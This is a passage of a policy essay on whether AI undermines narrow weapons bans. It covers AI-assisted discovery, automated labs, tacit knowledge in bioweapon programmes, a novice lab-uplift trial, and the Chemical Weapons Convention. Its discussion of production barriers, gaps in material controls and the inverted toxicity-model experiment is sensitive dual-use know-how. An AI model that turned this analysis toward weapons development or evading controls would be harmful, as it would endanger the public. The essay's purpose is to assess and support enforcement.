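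A few days after the announcement, Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who had recently finished his doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, said the discovery was essentially the same as his own unpublished one. He had used Claude extensively in his research and given it drafts of his dissertation and material describing these systems. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) reports his team's account of sharing its research with Claude.

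Mestre doesn't accuse Anthropic of deliberately taking his work, and says he could not prove it. He thinks information about his research may have reached the model in training, but finds it more plausible that the search relied on more human knowledge and direction than the word "autonomous" suggests. Ilya Finkelstein, a molecular biologist at the University of Texas at Austin, likewise pointed out that four of the paper's six authors are senior molecular biologists. Anthropic may also have reached the result independently, since separate research groups often make the same discovery at about the same time.

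Yoon and colleagues have some evidence that Claude made the discovery by looking at the data. Records of its work show it examining the DNA directly and recognising the unusual repeats, and the researchers traced this to signals inside the Mythos 5 model that respond to repeated DNA. This makes it unlikely that Claude recited the answer, but it doesn't rule out that earlier reading made it more likely to treat this pattern as important. A better test would repeat the search with a model whose training ended before Mestre first shared his work, and with instructions written by people who aren't experts in these enzymes.

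If Anthropic's account is right, an AI system can notice something important in public data without being told to look for it, which goes beyond solving a well-defined problem. But the agents could search so quickly because other people had already collected the DNA. Finding out what the biological system does still requires laboratory work, and Gustavo Sudre, who studies AI and genomics at King's College London, told CNN that most of the work is in turning an interesting pattern into useful knowledge. If the search takes 10% of the time needed to develop a useful tool, the speed-up formula implies that even an instant search would make the whole project only about 1.1 times as fast.

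### Whether automated laboratories remove the bottleneck

Robots could speed up the other 90%. Amodei imagines a virtual biologist that, rather than just analysing other people's data, designs experiments and then controls laboratory robots or tells human assistants what to do, as a professor directs graduate students. AI systems already do some of this. Yoon and colleagues cite projects in which AI agents planned and carried out chemical syntheses, and others in which AI systems proposed drug candidates and gene-editing experiments that laboratory tests then confirmed. Anthropic is investing in ways for its agents to operate physical devices safely.

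Robots are good at repeating a standard procedure thousands of times, but research also involves many awkward tasks that a scientist does only once. Yuval Elani, who works on biochemical technologies at Imperial College London, told CNN that a good student does these almost instinctively and that robots aren't close to matching them. The most automated fields will therefore probably be those where a single standard test can answer many questions, such as the test of whether the phages killed the bacteria.

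Full automation would not remove the time spent waiting for cells to grow. Suppose a project's time is 70% reasoning, 20% handling samples and 10% waiting for cells to grow. If reasoning becomes 100 times faster and robots make the handling 10 times faster, the project takes 0.007 + 0.02 + 0.1 = 0.127 of its original time, so it is nearly eight times faster. Without the robots, it would be about three times faster. However good the AI system and the robots become, the wait for cells to grow keeps the project from becoming more than ten times faster. An automated laboratory can get round this limit only by growing many cultures at once, which helps when the experimenter can plan the tests in advance.

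Automated laboratories would weaken the bottleneck considerably without removing it. They might also make it easier to guard by turning it into a chokepoint, which is a material, machine or service that a forbidden project needs and that few suppliers control. An ordinary scientist with a bench and some chemicals can work unobserved, but a customer who sends instructions over the internet to a company's robots leaves a record of every step, and the company can check who they are and refuse the job. Even in Yudkowsky's story, the humans enter the other universe by sending orders to its laboratories and tricking one of its inhabitants into mixing the results, and they succeed because nobody checks the orders.

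DNA suppliers are already in a similar position. The heads of several leading AI companies have signed an open letter urging the United States to require suppliers to check every order for dangerous sequences and confirm that the customer is legitimate. Hindustan Times reports that Congress has not yet passed such a law. The letter also covers manufacturers of machines that make DNA. This is necessary because a customer who owns such a machine no longer needs the supplier.

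Automated laboratories could escape control in the same way. If they remained large, expensive and few, a small group would have to hire one, which would make them a strong chokepoint. If the equipment became cheap enough for a small group to own, the robots would help it do experiments for which it lacked both staff and training. Governments can build their own laboratories in either case. Even when a group has to hire a laboratory, the operator must recognise a forbidden project from the experiments it requires, which is hard when each experiment looks like ordinary science on its own.

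## From correct instructions to a working product

A group that can't hire an automated laboratory has to do the work by hand. Under the sufficiency premise, this is a small obstacle, because having the knowledge is close to having the working technology. Weapons programmes give some idea of what happens when people have instructions but lack hands-on experience, and one large trial has put novices in a laboratory with AI help.

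### The argument that nuclear weapons could be uninvented

Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* quotes definitions of explicit and tacit knowledge by the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi. Explicit knowledge is information that people can put into words or symbols, and can therefore store, copy and send in documents. Tacit knowledge is knowledge that nobody has put into words, and perhaps nobody can, so it is hard to pass on without personal contact. If nobody has bothered to describe a skill, a better manual may be enough to teach it, but if nobody can describe it, people have to practise.

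In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, the sociologists MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) argued that designing a nuclear bomb depends on tacit knowledge. Physicists on the wartime bomb project had expected producing the plutonium or enriched uranium to be the hard part. One of them, Eugene Wigner, advised Edward Teller not to join Los Alamos because designing the weapon would be too easy. As MacKenzie and Spinardi recounted in The Independent, Los Alamos eventually had several thousand staff, many of them working on engineering problems the physicists had underestimated.

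They concluded that if weapons design stopped and the old designers trained no successors, nuclear weapons would in a qualified sense be uninvented. A government that wanted them back would have to do something closer to reinventing them than to copying them. This is encouraging for narrow bans, because a ban on making a weapon would gradually erode the ability to make it, even if every document survived. *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament* (Ritchie, 2023) lists the erosion of tacit knowledge among the things that would make disarmament hard to reverse.

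The Livermore experiment suggests that reinvention might not take long. Its young physicists had never worked with a weapons designer but still produced a credible design in three man-years. However, they never had to build it, and the engineering was what had surprised the people at Los Alamos.

### Soviet plants that had the instructions

Biological weapons provide a more direct test. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies biodefence at George Mason University, collected an oral history of the American and Soviet programmes, as she explains in Hear This Idea's *Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley on Barriers to Bioweapons*. In one case, a plant at Stepnogorsk, in Kazakhstan, was supposed to produce an anthrax weapon that a Russian institute had designed. The plant received samples and extensive protocols, but its staff needed five years to make the weapon. According to her *Rethinking the De-skilling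 Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, they filled the gaps in their knowledge only when some of the designers came to work beside them. Adapting the process to local equipment and conditions then took three more years of experiments, and the result differed from the original. A Soviet smallpox weapon also needed its designers on site before another plant could produce it.

These plants had money, materials, trained staff and government support, so their trouble counts heavily against the sufficiency premise. It is weaker evidence about a small group, which might settle for much less than industrial production. The plants eventually succeeded, once someone who knew the work could watch the staff and correct their mistakes.

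Ben Ouagrham-Gormley thinks people who worry about AI define tacit knowledge too narrowly, as a set of laboratory tips that someone could write down. Some of a scientist's skill is unconscious, and a colleague picks it up over months without either of them noticing. A team can also know things that no single member knows, and that knowledge is lost when the team breaks up. Secret programmes are bad at building this kind of knowledge because the way they organise to avoid detection makes it harder for people to learn from one another. After making an agent, a group still has to release it effectively. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* recounts that the cult Aum Shinrikyo made sarin but released it clumsily.

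In *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse*, Collins and Thorne (2026) suggest that specialists pass on the missing knowledge in conversation. Collins once sent gravitational-wave physicists a paper that attacked the standard design of their detectors. One called it professionally done, but they all chose to ignore it because they didn't know the author or the journal and recognised the style of a familiar kind of crank. Language models are trained on written text, but specialists learn this sort of judgement largely by talking to one another.

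That is a real weakness at the frontier of research, but someone who breaks a ban on an existing weapon is repeating settled work. Collins and Thorne themselves say that machines could contribute to what they call hypernormal sciences, such as molecular biology, where researchers agree so completely on procedure that progress consists of solving set puzzles. They think this work also rests on tacit knowledge, but their argument about conversation is least reassuring in such sciences, and molecular biology is one of the fields where people worry most about misuse.

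### A trial with 153 novices

By early 2025 OpenAI's o3 model was beating 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities, according to METR (2026), an organisation that measures AI capabilities. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such models would help beginners do laboratory work.

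They recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and gave them 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory. Participants had five tasks that together resembled making a virus from its known genetic sequence: measuring small volumes of liquid, growing human cells, assembling DNA, producing a harmless virus and measuring RNA. The middle three made up the core sequence. All participants first had safety training and a four-hour course in using AI models. Nobody taught them laboratory techniques or told them which methods and materials to use, but they could try each task as often as they liked.

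The researchers randomly assigned 76 people to use the internet without AI and 77 to use the internet with the leading mid-2025 models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. These models ran without the classifiers that normally block dangerous conversations. The staff who judged the results didn't know which group each sample came from.

| Share who succeeded | With AI models | Internet only |
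|---|---|---|
| Core sequence | 5.2% | 6.6% |
| Growing cells, all participants | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Growing cells, regular attenders | 79.7% | 62.5% |

Only four people with AI and five without it completed the core sequence, so that comparison shows no benefit. People with AI succeeded at growing cells more often, and about six days sooner. The difference in success rate was just short of statistical significance for all participants and significant for the 128 who attended regularly.

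Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues afterwards combined all five tasks in one statistical model. They estimated that AI help makes a person about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind, with a 95% interval from 0.74 (a modest hindrance) to 2.62. They put the chance of at least some benefit at about 85%. They also divided the work into 22 smaller steps, and at 21 of these, a larger share of the AI group succeeded than of the group without AI.

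The trial was too small because fewer participants succeeded than its designers expected. They had assumed that 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group would complete the core sequence. With so few successes, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, by Active Site, the non-profit that ran the trial, notes that one or two lucky participants could have changed the main result. It still considers a large effect unlikely, which seems right for the models of 2025.

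Unlike the trial's participants, real violators would have to find the materials, set up a laboratory and join the separate tasks into one project. But they might have more than eight weeks, and they could study at home, which the trial forbade.

### How small gains add up over many steps

Olvera's *AI Can Help Plan a Bioweapon. Building One is Still Hard* identifies the length of the project as the main protection. If a project has seven steps and each has a 50% chance of working, the whole project succeeds less than 1% of the time. Help with one or two steps hardly changes that, but help with every step would, because the gains multiply. If AI raised each step from 50% to 70%, the same 1.4-times gain estimated in the trial, the chance of success would rise from 0.8% to 8.2%. The trial showed no sign of this multiplication. The statistical model's estimated gain for the whole core sequence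 was only 1.3 times, again with a wide interval.

The calculation also assumes that people get only one attempt at each step. With three independent attempts, a step with a 50% chance of success works 87.5% of the time, and the chain of seven works 39% of the time without any AI help. But attempts are independent only if failures are due to chance. Someone who contaminates every sample through poor technique will fail the third time for the same reason as the first, unless somebody points out the mistake. Identifying such mistakes so that later attempts can succeed may be the main use of a good assistant.

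### Wrong advice in the transcripts

Some readers took the trial as proof that tacit knowledge protects against AI-assisted novices. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak, Admans and colleagues, November 2026) offers a different explanation, which is that the models often gave bad advice. The researchers, from the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio and the research institute RAND, found this by reading the participants' conversations with the models.

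The reanalysis looked most closely at the DNA task, in which participants had to choose the right pieces from a supplied set before joining them. In the original analysis, 60 people in the AI group requested materials, 56 of them requested the right pieces, and 12 completed the task, which implied a 21% success rate for the hands-on work. But many people had requested several pieces, so having the right ones among them didn't show that they knew which to use. Their notebooks showed that 27 of the 60 used the wrong pieces in their last attempt, and four more used the wrong method to join them. Of the 29 who could have succeeded, 12 did, so the success rate for the hands-on work was about 41%.

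Joe Torres, one of the trial's senior researchers, says in Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* that the models would "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong". Ben Ouagrham-Gormley had argued that beginners can't recognise such errors, and the transcripts support her. But her argument weakens as models make fewer of them.

Many people in the trial had incorrect instructions, so it did not test whether people fail with correct ones. The best evidence on that point is the 29 who made the right choices, of whom 17 still failed, though some of those may have received bad advice later. If all 60 had chosen correctly and succeeded at the same rate, about 25 would have finished instead of 12. This estimate is probably too high, because people who chose correctly were likely to be better at the rest of the work too. On these figures, better advice might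 double the number who succeed at this task, but most people would still fail.

Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the serious mistakes and cope better with badly worded questions. They compared the models' advice, and nobody appears to have published a laboratory trial in which novices worked with 2026 models. The 2025 result therefore gives little reassurance about current systems, but it isn't evidence that they would do much better.

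### Larger gains at the computer

Models helped novices far more when the work was done entirely on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang et al., 2026), novices worked on eight sets of biosecurity-relevant biology tasks, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Those with AI models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (interval 2.63 to 6.87). Novices with models also did better than trained experts on several of the tests, according to Scale AI, whose researchers led the study.

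The gap between 4.16 and 1.4 can't be attributed to tacit knowledge alone, because the studies used different people and tasks, and one counted correct answers while the other counted finished laboratory work. Still, the whole range for the computer tasks lies above the best estimate for laboratory work, as we would expect if models supply knowledge more easily than skill.

The models often did better alone than with a novice. On a virology troubleshooting test that Hindustan Times described, experts averaged 22% on the parts they took, novices with AI scored 28%, and the latest models alone scored between 55% and 61%. The test required no hands-on lab work, so a lack of manual skill can't explain why novices with AI scored lower than the models alone. The novices may have asked poor questions or rejected good answers. An AI agent that does the planning and tells the person only what to do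 next could avoid much of this drop in performance.

### Whether an AI tutor could teach by camera

At Stepnogorsk, the remedy was a visit from people who could watch the work. An AI system with a camera might help a beginner in the same way, without having to put the whole skill into words. A swimming coach can see that a pupil's elbow is too low without being able to describe every movement of a good stroke, and the pupil then learns by practising. If tacit knowledge can spread this way, the sufficiency premise becomes more plausible as AI systems get better at interpreting video.

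The trial offers some support for this idea. Experts had expected the cell-growing task to depend heavily on mentors, because it requires sterile technique and an eye for healthy cells. Yet more than half of the internet group managed it without a teacher. Both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any AI model, which suggests that people can learn some bench skills from videos. Revill and Jefferson had already argued, in a paper on bioterrorism, that communications technology had partly eroded the barrier of tacit knowledge.

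In the same trial, about 60% of the AI group sent the models pictures of their work, but people who sent more pictures were no more likely to succeed at growing cells. This is only weak evidence against a camera tutor, because people in difficulty may have sent more pictures, and a photograph taken after a mistake doesn't show how it happened. A tutor watching continuously could catch the mistake as it was made.

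Even that tutor would miss things a camera can't detect, such as how hard someone is pressing. In biology, a beginner may also have to wait days to learn that a step failed, and the tutor may not know which of a hundred movements caused the failure. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley would add that one tutor with one pupil can't recreate what a team knows. But the uninvention argument depends on skill being lost when the people who have it die, and recordings of skilled people at work could train both later beginners and the systems that teach them.

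Hong and colleagues tested only novices. AI might help a trained biologist moving into an unfamiliar speciality more, because that person can recognise bad advice and already has most of the manual skill. American universities award nearly 10,000 doctorates in the biological and biomedical sciences every year, Transformer notes, and biological attacks remain extremely rare, so very few people with the skill seem willing to use it for an attack. That would be less reassuring if AI tutors gave the same skill to a much larger and less selected group, because even a tiny fraction of millions of people could be a large number of willing attackers.

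## Why the chemical weapons ban holds although the chemistry is public

The science behind the best-known chemical weapons has been public for decades, and universities and companies have trained millions of people in chemistry, many of whom could learn to use it. The ban on these weapons therefore already faces much of what AI is supposed to bring about. If that were enough to make a narrow ban unenforceable, this one should have collapsed. Instead it has lasted since 1997, with some serious breaches, which makes it the main counterexample to the argument that AI will make such bans unenforceable. How strong a counterexample it is depends on why it has lasted.

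### What the Convention forbids

Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention may not develop, make, stockpile, transfer or use chemical weapons, and they must destroy any they have. In the text published by NTI, an American non-profit, chemical weapons include toxic chemicals and their precursors (the chemicals used to make them) "except where intended for purposes not prohibited under this Convention". The types and quantities must also fit the permitted purpose. Lawyers call this the general-purpose criterion, because whether a chemical is banned depends on what its holder intends to do with it. For example, a water company may keep tonnes of chlorine to treat water, but chlorine put in a cylinder to be dropped on a village is a chemical weapon.

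The Chemical Weapons Convention (text from the University of Oslo) defines a toxic chemical broadly, as any chemical whose action on life processes can kill, temporarily incapacitate or permanently harm people or animals, whatever its origin or method of production. The ban therefore covers poisons that nobody has invented yet, including any that an AI system might design. Members added the Novichok nerve agents to the Convention's lists only in 2019, after an attack with one in England, but using them as weapons had been illegal all along.

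Inspectors and customs officers need something more specific than a purpose, so the Convention also lists chemicals in three schedules. Schedule 1 contains toxic chemicals with little or no peaceful use that states developed or used mainly as weapons, according to the *WIMUNNY26 OPCW Study Guide* (2025), a student guide from the World Federation of United Nations Associations. Schedule 2 contains chemicals with some small-scale legitimate uses, and Schedule 3 contains those that industry makes in large quantities. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), in The Hague, administers the Convention and inspects declared plants. Each new member has 30 days to submit its declarations, according to the OPCW's *Chemical Weapons Convention*, a summary of the treaty. A member can also demand a challenge inspection of any site in another member's territory, declared or not, but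 no member did so in the Convention's first 25 years.

The Chemical Weapons Convention had 193 members in November 2026, according to *OPCW kicks off conference in The Hague*, by the Russian state news agency TASS. Only Egypt, Israel, North Korea and South Sudan remain outside it. Members declared 72,304 tonnes of chemical weapons. NACWC, India's national authority for the Convention, puts 70,493 tonnes of that total in the most dangerous category. The United States destroyed the last of the 72,304 tonnes in 2023. Members also declared 97 production plants, then destroyed 74 and converted 23 to peaceful use. However, about 25,000 of the 174,417 old weapons that Japan had declared as abandoned in China still awaited destruction in January 2026.

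That last figure comes from OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026), which also reports 200 industrial inspections in 39 countries during 2025. Inspectors visited 11 Schedule 1 sites, 49 Schedule 2 sites, 10 Schedule 3 sites and 130 other chemical plants. The organisation planned 210 inspections for 2026 but warned that insecurity and rising costs might prevent some of them. Several thousand plants are open to inspection, so most can go years without one.

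### Syria, the poisonings and Ukraine

Syria joined the Convention in 2013 under threat of American air strikes. According to American intelligence, a suspected chemical attack on Eastern Ghouta, a suburb of Damascus, had killed more than 1,000 people. The Syrian government denied responsibility but gave up about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. It did not declare its whole programme and tried to mislead the inspectors, as L'Orient Today's *Syria begins destroying Assad-era chemical weapon materials* reports. The government also went on using chemical weapons. OPCW investigators have attributed six attacks to its forces and one to Islamic State.

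The scale of the deception became clearer after President Assad fell in December 2024 and the new government let the inspectors in. Syria had declared 26 sites, and information given to the OPCW suggests more than 100 others may have been involved, according to the United Nations' *Action Urgently Needed to Clarify, Eliminate Syria's Chemical Weapons*. The newspaper Asharq Al-Awsat reports that the inspectors found a large quantity of undeclared weapons in May 2026. In August they verified the destruction of 42 aerial bombs, the first Syrian chemical munitions they had seen destroyed since 2014.

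Russia is the other main suspect. The British foreign ministry's *National Statement of the United Kingdom at the OPCW 113th Executive Council* blames it for using Novichok agents in England in 2018, which led to the death of Dawn Sturgess, and against the opposition leader Alexei Navalny in 2020. Britain and four other European governments also concluded that Navalny died in 2024 from epibatidine, a toxin first found in a frog. Russia denies all of this. The OPCW's head at the time replied to the five governments that any toxic chemical used to harm people is a chemical weapon, whether it comes from an animal or a laboratory. This follows from the general-purpose criterion, which applies whether or not a chemical is on a list.

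OPCW experts have visited Ukraine three times and confirmed the presence of CS, a tear gas, in several samples from the battlefield. Police may use tear gas, but the Convention forbids it as a method of warfare. The OPCW has recorded allegations against both sides, but it can't set up a system to identify perpetrators outside Syria unless its members agree. Ukraine published its own investigation in November 2026. In the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Statement to the 31st Session of the Conference of the States Parties*, Britain endorsed the investigation's conclusion that Russia is using tear gas against Ukrainian troops and added that OPCW staff had found its methods up to their own standards. Further allegations come from the civil war in Sudan, where the OPCW cannot investigate on its own initiative.

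The ban is sometimes broken, but it holds in the sense that almost every government able to make these weapons appears to have none, no member claims a right to use them, and confirmed use since 1997 has come from a handful of actors. During the First World War, by comparison, armies on both sides used gas routinely for more than three years. The ban failed the people of Eastern Ghouta, but it has worked well for most of the world if enforceability means keeping violations to a number that society can bear.

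### Aum Shinrikyo's attempt

The best evidence on what non-state groups can do comes from Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult whose leader preached that an apocalyptic war was coming. It is best known for releasing the nerve agent sarin on the Tokyo underground in March 1995, before the Convention entered into force. Danzig, Sageman and colleagues (2012), in *Aum Shinrikyo*, reconstructed the cult's weapons programmes using long interviews with key members, including some on death row (NTI, *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*).

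The cult had far more resources than most terrorists. It had thousands of members and a fortune from their donations and its businesses, and by common estimates it spent tens of millions of dollars on chemical weapons. Dozens of members worked on the programme, including a chief chemist with a master's degree in organic chemistry, and the cult could buy supplies through its own companies. The police were slow to investigate, partly because it was a registered religion. It began its biological work in 1990 and its chemical work in 1993.

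The cult planned a factory to make sarin by the tonne, but it only ever made kilograms. Accidents injured its members, and its attempts to kill chosen enemies failed. Its attack on the city of Matsumoto in June 1994 killed eight people. For the Tokyo attack, it used a hurried and impure batch because it expected a police raid. That attack eventually killed thirteen people and injured more than 5,500, according to Zanders in *Assessing the Risk of Chemical and Biological Weapons Proliferation to Terrorists*. Other terrorists killed more than 190 people by bombing Madrid's commuter trains in 2004, with far less money and preparation.

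Danzig and colleagues thought the cult's chemical programme had been more capable than the Tokyo attack suggests, which makes the attack weaker evidence than it looks that such weapons are hard to make and deliver. A few months before the attack, a newspaper reported traces of sarin near the cult's compound, and the cult stopped production and destroyed what it had. This exposure, as well as incompetence, kept the death toll down. The cult's biological programme failed completely. In CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011), Danzig explains that growing bacteria takes a "hands-on feel", whereas in chemistry, "if you're appropriately trained, you follow the recipe". On his account, the need for tacit knowledge protects less well against chemical weapons than against biological ones.

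The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence* reports that several people working on biological risks named Aum as the kind of group that AI tools could help. For its chemical work, though, the cult already had trained chemists. It lacked experience of working on a large scale, competent management and time. A good AI adviser might have supplied some of the experience, but it could hardly have made the leader willing to hear bad news. Danzig and colleagues found that the cult's strict hierarchy, which got the programmes started and funded, also distorted how members judged their progress. A group with no chemist would gain more from AI, but it would still face the problems that Aum could not overcome even with a great deal of money.

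### Rival explanations

Writers on chemical weapons have proposed several reasons why so few people use them. Each reason implies a different outcome when AI gives many more people the expertise of a trained chemist.

| Explanation | What it mainly affects | If AI spreads expertise |
|---|---|---|
| Low military value | Whether armies want the weapons | No change |
| Taboo | Whether states and most people are willing to use them | Little change, unless frequent use wears the taboo down |
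| Inspection and fear of exposure | Whether states expect to get away with it | Mixed, since both cheats and inspectors get help |
| Control of materials | Whether someone stops a maker in time | Weaker, if AI finds ways round the lists |
| Difficulty of production and delivery | Whether a willing group succeeds | Much weaker |
| Few people want to | How many groups try | No direct change, but more of those who try succeed |

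The explanations can all be partly true, and the breaches help to show how much each contributes.

#### Low military value

The military historian Bret Devereaux, in the blog essay ACOUP's *Collections* (2020), attributes modern armies' restraint to self-interest. These armies survive by moving, dispersing and hiding, while gas does most harm to people who stay in one place and have no masks. Against a trained and well-equipped enemy, a commander usually achieves more with explosives, and gas would slow his own advance. On this view, the Convention required the strongest armies to give up a weapon that was of little use to them.

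The First World War provides some support. By its end, gas shells made up as much as 40% of artillery ammunition by some estimates, but gas caused only about 1% of military deaths. Deaths understate its effect, because gas injured many more people and forced whole armies to wear masks. Later use also fits. In Carnegie Council's *The Living Legacy of WWI* (2018), Zach Dorfman observes that chemical weapons disappeared from wars between great powers but were used against weaker opponents. Syria's government used them on rebels and civilians who mostly had no protection, and even there, conventional weapons caused nearly all the deaths.

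Devereaux's explanation fits the stockpiles less well. The United States and the Soviet Union kept tens of thousands of tonnes of chemical weapons through the Cold War, which is hard to explain if the weapons were useless. Even if the two countries wanted them only to deter each other, a weapon with no military value would not deter anyone. Battlefield value also does not explain the poisonings in England and Russia, where the aim was to kill one person.

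#### The taboo

The political scientist Richard Price gives more weight to a moral and legal taboo. In BackStory's *Segment from Rules of Engagement*, an interview for an American history programme, he recalls that everyone expected the Second World War to be a chemical war. But the Geneva Protocol of 1925 had banned the use of gas, which gave officials a reason to refuse money for it. President Roosevelt held that America wasn't supposed to use such weapons, so the military didn't get the funds it asked for. The taboo therefore affected budgets years before anyone had to make a decision on a battlefield, and an army that hasn't prepared for gas warfare can't easily start it.

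Strong armies would show restraint whether the reason was a taboo or gas's low military value, so their restraint can't show which is at work. The two explanations predict different behavior where gas would be useful. The war in Ukraine is the closest test, because for long periods the front has barely moved and soldiers have fought from trenches. If low value were the whole explanation, gas should have returned on a large scale. The OPCW has confirmed only a tear gas that police forces use legally, the mildest violation available. This fits well with Price's idea of thresholds, since a government that wants to avoid an obvious breach would choose the substance that looks least like one. Britain alleges that Russia also uses other toxic chemicals, and if investigators confirm large-scale use of something deadlier, the taboo will look weaker.

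Factors other than the taboo may explain why Russia hasn't used nerve agents in Ukraine. Ukrainian soldiers have masks, Russia says it has destroyed its stockpile, and it may fear how Western governments would respond. The taboo also failed to restrain Assad's government or Islamic State. But Assad's government denied using chemical weapons, as Russia does now, which shows that accused governments still expect others to condemn their use. The taboo depends on people caring what others think, so it offers no protection against a cult that expects the world to end.

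#### Inspection and the fear of exposure

Whether inspection deters a state depends on the penalty as well as the chance of detection, and in Syria the penalty mattered more. In 2013, under threat of air strikes, the government surrendered most of its stockpile within months. The OPCW later identified 26 gaps and contradictions in Syria's declarations, and by March 2026 it had resolved only seven. The inspectors had known for years that the declarations were incomplete, but Russia protected Syria in the UN Security Council, so the government faced little penalty for being exposed.

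Russia itself has faced modest consequences. It lost its seat on the OPCW's executive council in 2023, when it received 65 of the 66 votes it needed, and only 51 countries voted for it in 2025, according to TASS's *Russia says OPCW executive council election not above board*. Losing a committee seat is unlikely to deter a government that is willing to poison its opponents abroad. Fear of exposure probably does more to restrain the many governments that depend on foreign trade and allies and would gain little from chemical weapons.

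Inspection is also harder than the treaty suggests, even when the host cooperates. In January 2026, OPCW inspectors went to a Syrian military base to examine 75 undeclared cylinders that might have been chemical weapons. They had asked the new government to leave the cylinders in place. When they arrived, Syrian officials said the cylinders were gone and no one there knew where. The next day the authorities said the cylinders had left the base a month earlier and had reportedly been destroyed at a scrapyard. The government opened an investigation. If 75 metal cylinders can disappear despite the host's cooperation, inspectors have little hope of finding a project that leaves no large objects behind.

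#### Controls on materials, and the toxic molecules of 2022

Suppliers and customs officers watch for chemicals listed in the Convention's schedules and similar lists. These controls had little effect on Aum, which bought its chemicals before the Convention applied. Syrian forces later repeatedly used chlorine, which is not on the schedules because water systems need it. The general-purpose criterion, which bans chemicals by purpose, made that use illegal but gave suppliers no reason to refuse an order, and customs officers can usually check only what a chemical is.

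AI could widen this gap by proposing chemicals that nobody has listed. In 2022 Fabio Urbina and colleagues at Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, an American company that uses AI to search for medicines, reported testing this with two European security specialists. The company's software normally avoids toxic molecules. The researchers reversed it to favor them, and within six hours it had generated tens of thousands of molecules that it predicted would be highly toxic, as Asimov Press' *AI Offers Poisons, People Make Decisions* recounts. Some were known chemical warfare agents. King's College London's *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* (2022) describes their paper as a thought experiment that became a computational proof, and as a "wake-up call" for companies in the field.

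The experiment proved less than the headlines suggested, because the researchers only predicted the molecules' toxicity and made none of them. A list of candidates also doesn't show which of them anyone could produce, store or deliver. Most importantly, would-be poisoners have never been short of deadly chemicals. Aum's troubles began after it had chosen one from the published literature. The result matters mainly for controls that rely on lists of named chemicals, because a new molecule won't be on them.

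The OPCW set up a group of 15 experts on AI, who worked through 2025 and discussed this experiment in their report, *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The group says illicit makers have been held back by the need for tacit knowledge, precursors, specialised equipment and supply chains. It concludes that AI planning tools can lower the technical barriers. It also warns that officials who monitor purchases may see only part of what is being done if people can order experiments from remote automated laboratories. Most of its evidence on these points comes from literature reviews and policy papers, and it doesn't estimate how far the barriers have fallen.

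The group wants the OPCW to keep a list of companies that sell AI tools for planning chemical synthesis, with special attention to those that don't check their users. It also wants the OPCW to work out with member states what misuse would look like, and suggests using AI to process members' declarations and to find gaps in the schedules before anyone else does. These steps are sensible because, as the group points out, the OPCW has no mandate to govern the misuse of AI. Remote laboratories may be the easiest part to monitor for now, since a RAND study the group cites found only 15 organisations running them.

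#### The small number of people who want to

According to *A review of the question of WMD terrorism* (2019), several senior American public figures and political scientists predicted after the Tokyo attack that terrorists would cause mass casualties with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons within five or ten years. Those predictions were wrong. Islamic State, which held territory and had access to university laboratories, made and used a crude mustard agent, but it killed far more people with guns and bombs.

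Difficulty can explain only part of this record, since many thousands of trained chemists could have tried. Most people willing to commit mass murder seem to prefer simpler, more certain methods. A recent University of Cambridge study, also described in The Irish Times, found that Boko Haram militants had used several AI chatbots for weapons engineering, such as designing explosive devices. This evidence covers only one group, and the chatbots may have refused to help with anything worse, but it suggests that a terrorist with a capable assistant may still ask for help with better bombs rather than chemical weapons.

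AI doesn't directly change this preference for explosives, but if it made chemical weapons seem as simple and certain to work, some people who now choose bombs would have less reason to.

### A technology that is cheap, decisive and easy to hide

The chemical weapons ban shows that public knowledge alone doesn't make a narrow ban unenforceable. It is weaker evidence that a ban would hold for a technology without the drawbacks of chemical weapons. Chemical weapons have low military value, which helps restrain armies from using them, but armies have a strong reason to want a decisive technology, meaning one that would win a war or kill on a vast scale. If the technology is also cheap, making it may not require a large plant or scarce materials that governments could control. If it is easy to hide as well, inspectors will struggle to detect violations, and the risk of being caught will deter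 few violators.

The general-purpose criterion would still work as a legal definition, because it needs no list of forbidden items, but it would be harder to apply. The purpose was obvious when inspectors found tonnes of nerve agent in a shell factory, but if they found a small amount of a substance with ordinary uses, they would have to prove what the owner meant to do with it.

The remaining explanations are the taboo and the small number of people who want to cause such harm. The taboo has a poor record when a state thinks a weapon is valuable and can conceal it. The Soviet Union joined the convention on biological weapons, which has no inspectors, and then built the anthrax plant at Stepnogorsk in violation of it. The United States had given up its own biological weapons a few years earlier and seems to have kept to that decision, but restraint by only one of the two superpowers is not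 enough if a weapon is decisive.

The scarcity of people willing to use such a technology offers only limited protection. There are about six billion adults in the world. If one in 100 million would use it and AI enabled all of them to succeed, there would be 60 attacks. Societies would survive 60 attacks like the one in Tokyo, terrible as they would be, but a single release of a sufficiently bad pathogen might kill millions.

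Few technologies have all three properties. Nuclear weapons are decisive, but they are expensive and hard to hide, so inspections and control of materials still work reasonably well against them. An engineered pathogen comes closest, but part of Devereaux's explanation still applies to states, because a disease that spreads easily would also kill the attacker's own people. That would not deter people who want such deaths, as some apocalyptic cults do, so a ban would depend mostly on how hard pathogens remain to engineer.

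## Banned technologies that consist only of software

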